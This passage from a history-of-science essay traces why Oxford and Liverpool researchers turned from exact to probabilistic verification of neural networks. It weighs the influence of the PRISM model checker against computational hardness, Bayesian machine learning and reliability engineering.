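PRISM probably did not set the direction from the start, since the first verifier, DLV, was not probabilistic. It used an SMT solver, and Huang and colleagues deliberately set aside a probabilistic measure of correctness. Their funding came from Mobile Autonomy, a robotics programme led by the engineer Paul Newman. The next tools, DeepGame and DeepGO, also gave non-probabilistic bounds.

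The grant cannot have started the change either, because it began in October 2019, after the first paper on Gaussian processes (September 2018) and the first on Bayesian neural networks (March 2019). Kwiatkowska listed both papers in her slides for a talk in September 2019 but still put "probabilistic guarantees" under future work. PRISM appears only in a link at the end of the slides.

The project's description also distinguishes it from PRISM. CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents* calls for "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods" and for techniques "which differ from conventional probabilistic verification". Much of the later work fits that description. Neither the certificates for Gaussian processes, which rely on inequalities and branch and bound, nor the later ones for Bayesian neural networks, which rely on bound propagation, use a model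 checker.

Bayesian machine learning is a second source of the Oxford work. In the 2019 paper, Kwiatkowska cites David MacKay's 1992 work for Bayesian neural networks and Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis for their uncertainty estimates. Stephen Roberts, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, co-wrote the paper on Gaussian process classification. Both kinds of model appealed to Kwiatkowska because their predictions include a measure of uncertainty. In the 2025 slides, she calls it "too strict" to require that no adversarial examples exist, and welcomes Bayesian neural networks because they allow "don't know" answers.

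The same slides describe PRISM and similar tools as "limited to state-based models" and present the extension of probabilistic verification to neural networks as still an open question, more than five years after the grant began. Kwiatkowska also writes that the main focus so far has been on deterministic networks. Her group has continued to publish exact and other non-probabilistic methods, including the 2025 verifier for graph neural networks.

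One project in the slides combines the sort of model PRISM was built for with a technique from statistics. A robot has to cross a crowd without knowing exactly where people will walk. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors represent its task as a Markov decision process in which the robot cannot see the full state. A separate program predicts the pedestrians' paths, and conformal prediction, the statistical technique, estimates how far wrong the predictions may be. A "shield" then blocks actions that would make the risk too high.

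PRISM's influence at Oxford is clearest in work on systems that move through states over time or have several decision-makers. It is much harder to find in work on single predictions, apart from the early sampling method.

### The cost of exact verification

The main rival explanation is that exact verification takes too long. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem that DeepGO solves is also NP-complete.

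A small construction shows why. Like the proof for DeepGO, it starts from 3-SAT, in which each clause has the form "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" and every clause must be true. Let each variable be a network input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and write "not $x_i$" as $1-x_i$. Now consider the score

$$\sum_{\text{clauses}}\big[1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)\big]\;-\;\sum_i\big[x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big].$$

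Each term in the first sum is at most 1, and equals 1 only if $a+b+c$ is at least 1. Each term in the second sum is zero if $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. With $m$ clauses, the score can therefore reach $m$ only if all the clauses can be true at once, so a verifier that checks whether the score can reach $m$ also solves 3-SAT.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical networks are easier. The annual competition VNN-COMP measures what verification tools can do in practice. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers run all the tools on the same type of cloud hardware, with settings chosen by the tools' developers, to compare their speed and the size of network they can handle.

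Exact verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, whose test networks had 300 ReLU neurons. No exact verifier could handle VGG16 when DLV ran on it, but the 2022 competition included problems on that network. Those problems allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, and a large network is much easier to verify when few inputs can change. In the 2025 slides, Kwiatkowska writes that methods based on convex relaxation, which includes bound propagation with straight lines, perform best in the competition. Many leading tools combine such bounds with splitting into cases, so they can still give an exact answer with enough time.

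In Durand and colleagues' 2026 tests, the exact verifier VENUS reached the time limit on many traffic signs, even for small camera movements. Kwiatkowska lists scaling, loose bounds and complex network designs as continuing problems. Exact verification of today's large language models and image generators is still far from feasible.

However, the amount of computation that exact answers require explains why researchers gave them up, but not why they chose probability. They could have accepted bounds that are certain but loose, which DeepGame and most bound propagation tools compute.

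Oxford's Bayesian work is particularly hard to explain as a way to save computation. Estimating a posterior safety probability can take hundreds of verifier runs, whereas an ordinary network needs one. The group did the extra computation to answer a different question, about uncertainty in the weights.

### Huang's account of the change at Liverpool

Huang himself attributes the turn to the amount of computation that formal verification requires. The University of Liverpool page describes his research as four stages, each responding to the limits of the one before. The first is formal verification, which he calls "the gold standard" but says is NP-hard and "doesn't scale to production networks". The second is tighter bounds from learning theory, and the third is conformal prediction and randomised smoothing, which he calls "the practical sweet spot". The fourth is the safety of generative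 AI.

The second stage used PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. Suppose that training changes a distribution over the weights from $P$ to $Q$. In a standard form of the bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

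Both errors are averages over networks drawn from $Q$, and KL measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. With 60,000 training images, 95% confidence and a KL of 5,000, the square root is about 0.20. With a training error of 1%, the guaranteed error would be at most 21%, which is of little practical use. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would require a KL below 3.

Huang's laboratory tightened these bounds by accounting for correlations between the weights, but according to the page they are "still loose for large models". This supports his account, since weak results from learning theory are a good reason to look for another method. One of Liverpool's early probabilistic guarantees therefore came from learning theory rather than model checking.

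The four stages overlapped in practice. The laboratory published its safety framework based on operational testing in 2020, the same year as its first paper on weight correlation and several years before its work on smoothing and conformal prediction. It has also continued to work on deterministic guarantees. In 2025 it published one method for training networks that are easier to verify and another for repairing a network so that it is provably robust around given inputs.

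Huang has also given a reason that has little to do with how much computation verification takes. In his workshop slides, *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning* (2021), he writes that adversarial examples are inherent to deep learning and that errors "cannot be eliminated". He concludes that researchers should aim for an "acceptable level of safety" and consider how people use the models. In later slides, he adds that verification can handle only deterministic variables, while problems in machine learning are "mostly statistical". A faster exact verifier would not meet these objections, because it would only find more quickly that most networks have errors, without showing how often those errors matter.

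### Logic, reliability engineering and one Markov chain

Huang's background in logics of knowledge and strategy fits DLV's exhaustive search better than it fits the later statistical methods, but it still shows in how he writes requirements. One formula in his slides requires that, whenever the network makes a prediction, no small change to the input can alter the probability of the predicted label by more than a set amount. The outer part of the formula is ordinary temporal logic, which deals with what must always or eventually be true, and the inner part is about probabilities.

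The reliability work has a clearer origin. Zhao brought experience of conservative Bayesian inference from the earlier work with researchers at City, University of London, and Huang acknowledges that older software testing methods inspired the Liverpool model. Reliability engineers were estimating failure probabilities long before anyone verified neural networks. They used probability because a failure rate is a probability by definition, not because exact methods required too much computation.

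In one Liverpool paper, *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2021), Dong, Zhao and Huang do use probabilistic model checking, PRISM's field, to assess a wheeled robot whose controller learned by trial and error. They argue that safety alone is not enough, since a robot that drives in circles is safe but useless. They also measure how well the robot copes with sensor noise and how quickly it recovers from a risky situation.

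Their method works in three steps:

1. Record many of the robot's journeys and label each moment by its distance from the nearest obstacle, for instance more than 3 metres, 2 to 3 metres or 1 to 2 metres.
2. Count how often the robot moves from each level of risk to each other level, including a state for catastrophic failure, and use the proportions as the probabilities of a Markov chain.
3. Check the chain with an existing probabilistic model checker. Dong and colleagues name PRISM and Storm as examples of such tools.

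If five of 500 recorded steps that start from the highest level of risk end in catastrophic failure, the estimated probability that such a step ends in catastrophic failure is 0.01. Dong and colleagues found that standard training did not improve the dependability properties and that some of these properties conflicted with one another.

The guarantee is much weaker than the upper bounds Bacci and Parker obtained with PRISM, because the Liverpool chain is only an estimate from recorded journeys. The chain also treats a robot driving towards an obstacle the same as one driving away at the same distance.

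The paper does not show that PRISM set the direction of the Liverpool group's research. Dong and Zhao joined Huang's group in 2021, the year the paper appeared, and the group was already working on learning theory and reliability by then. Huang also knew about probabilistic model checking before he worked with Kwiatkowska, so even this connection may not have come through Oxford.

### Groups without a PRISM background

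Researchers with no evident connection to PRISM also turned to probability at about the same time. In the 2021 slides, Huang cites two examples as the state of the art in sampling. Webb and colleagues, working outside Kwiatkowska's group, studied rare failures. In a 2018 paper, Tsui-Wei Weng and others estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the size of once-in-a-century floods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published their version of randomised smoothing in 2019.

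These cases show that a background in PRISM was not necessary for the turn to probability. Liverpool's later methods also resemble them more than anything in PRISM, since Liverpool adopted smoothing and built on Webb and colleagues' definition of probabilistic robustness. But the field as a whole did not abandon deterministic verification, as VNN-COMP shows. Developers facing the same NP-hard problem often responded with better bounds and faster hardware.

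The comparison weakens the PRISM explanation less for Oxford. Webb, Weng and Cohen all studied single predictions, whereas Kwiatkowska and Parker also studied controllers that act repeatedly and agents that respond to opponents. PRISM and PRISM-games already had models and algorithms for those problems, and Parker and Norman were available to help adapt them.
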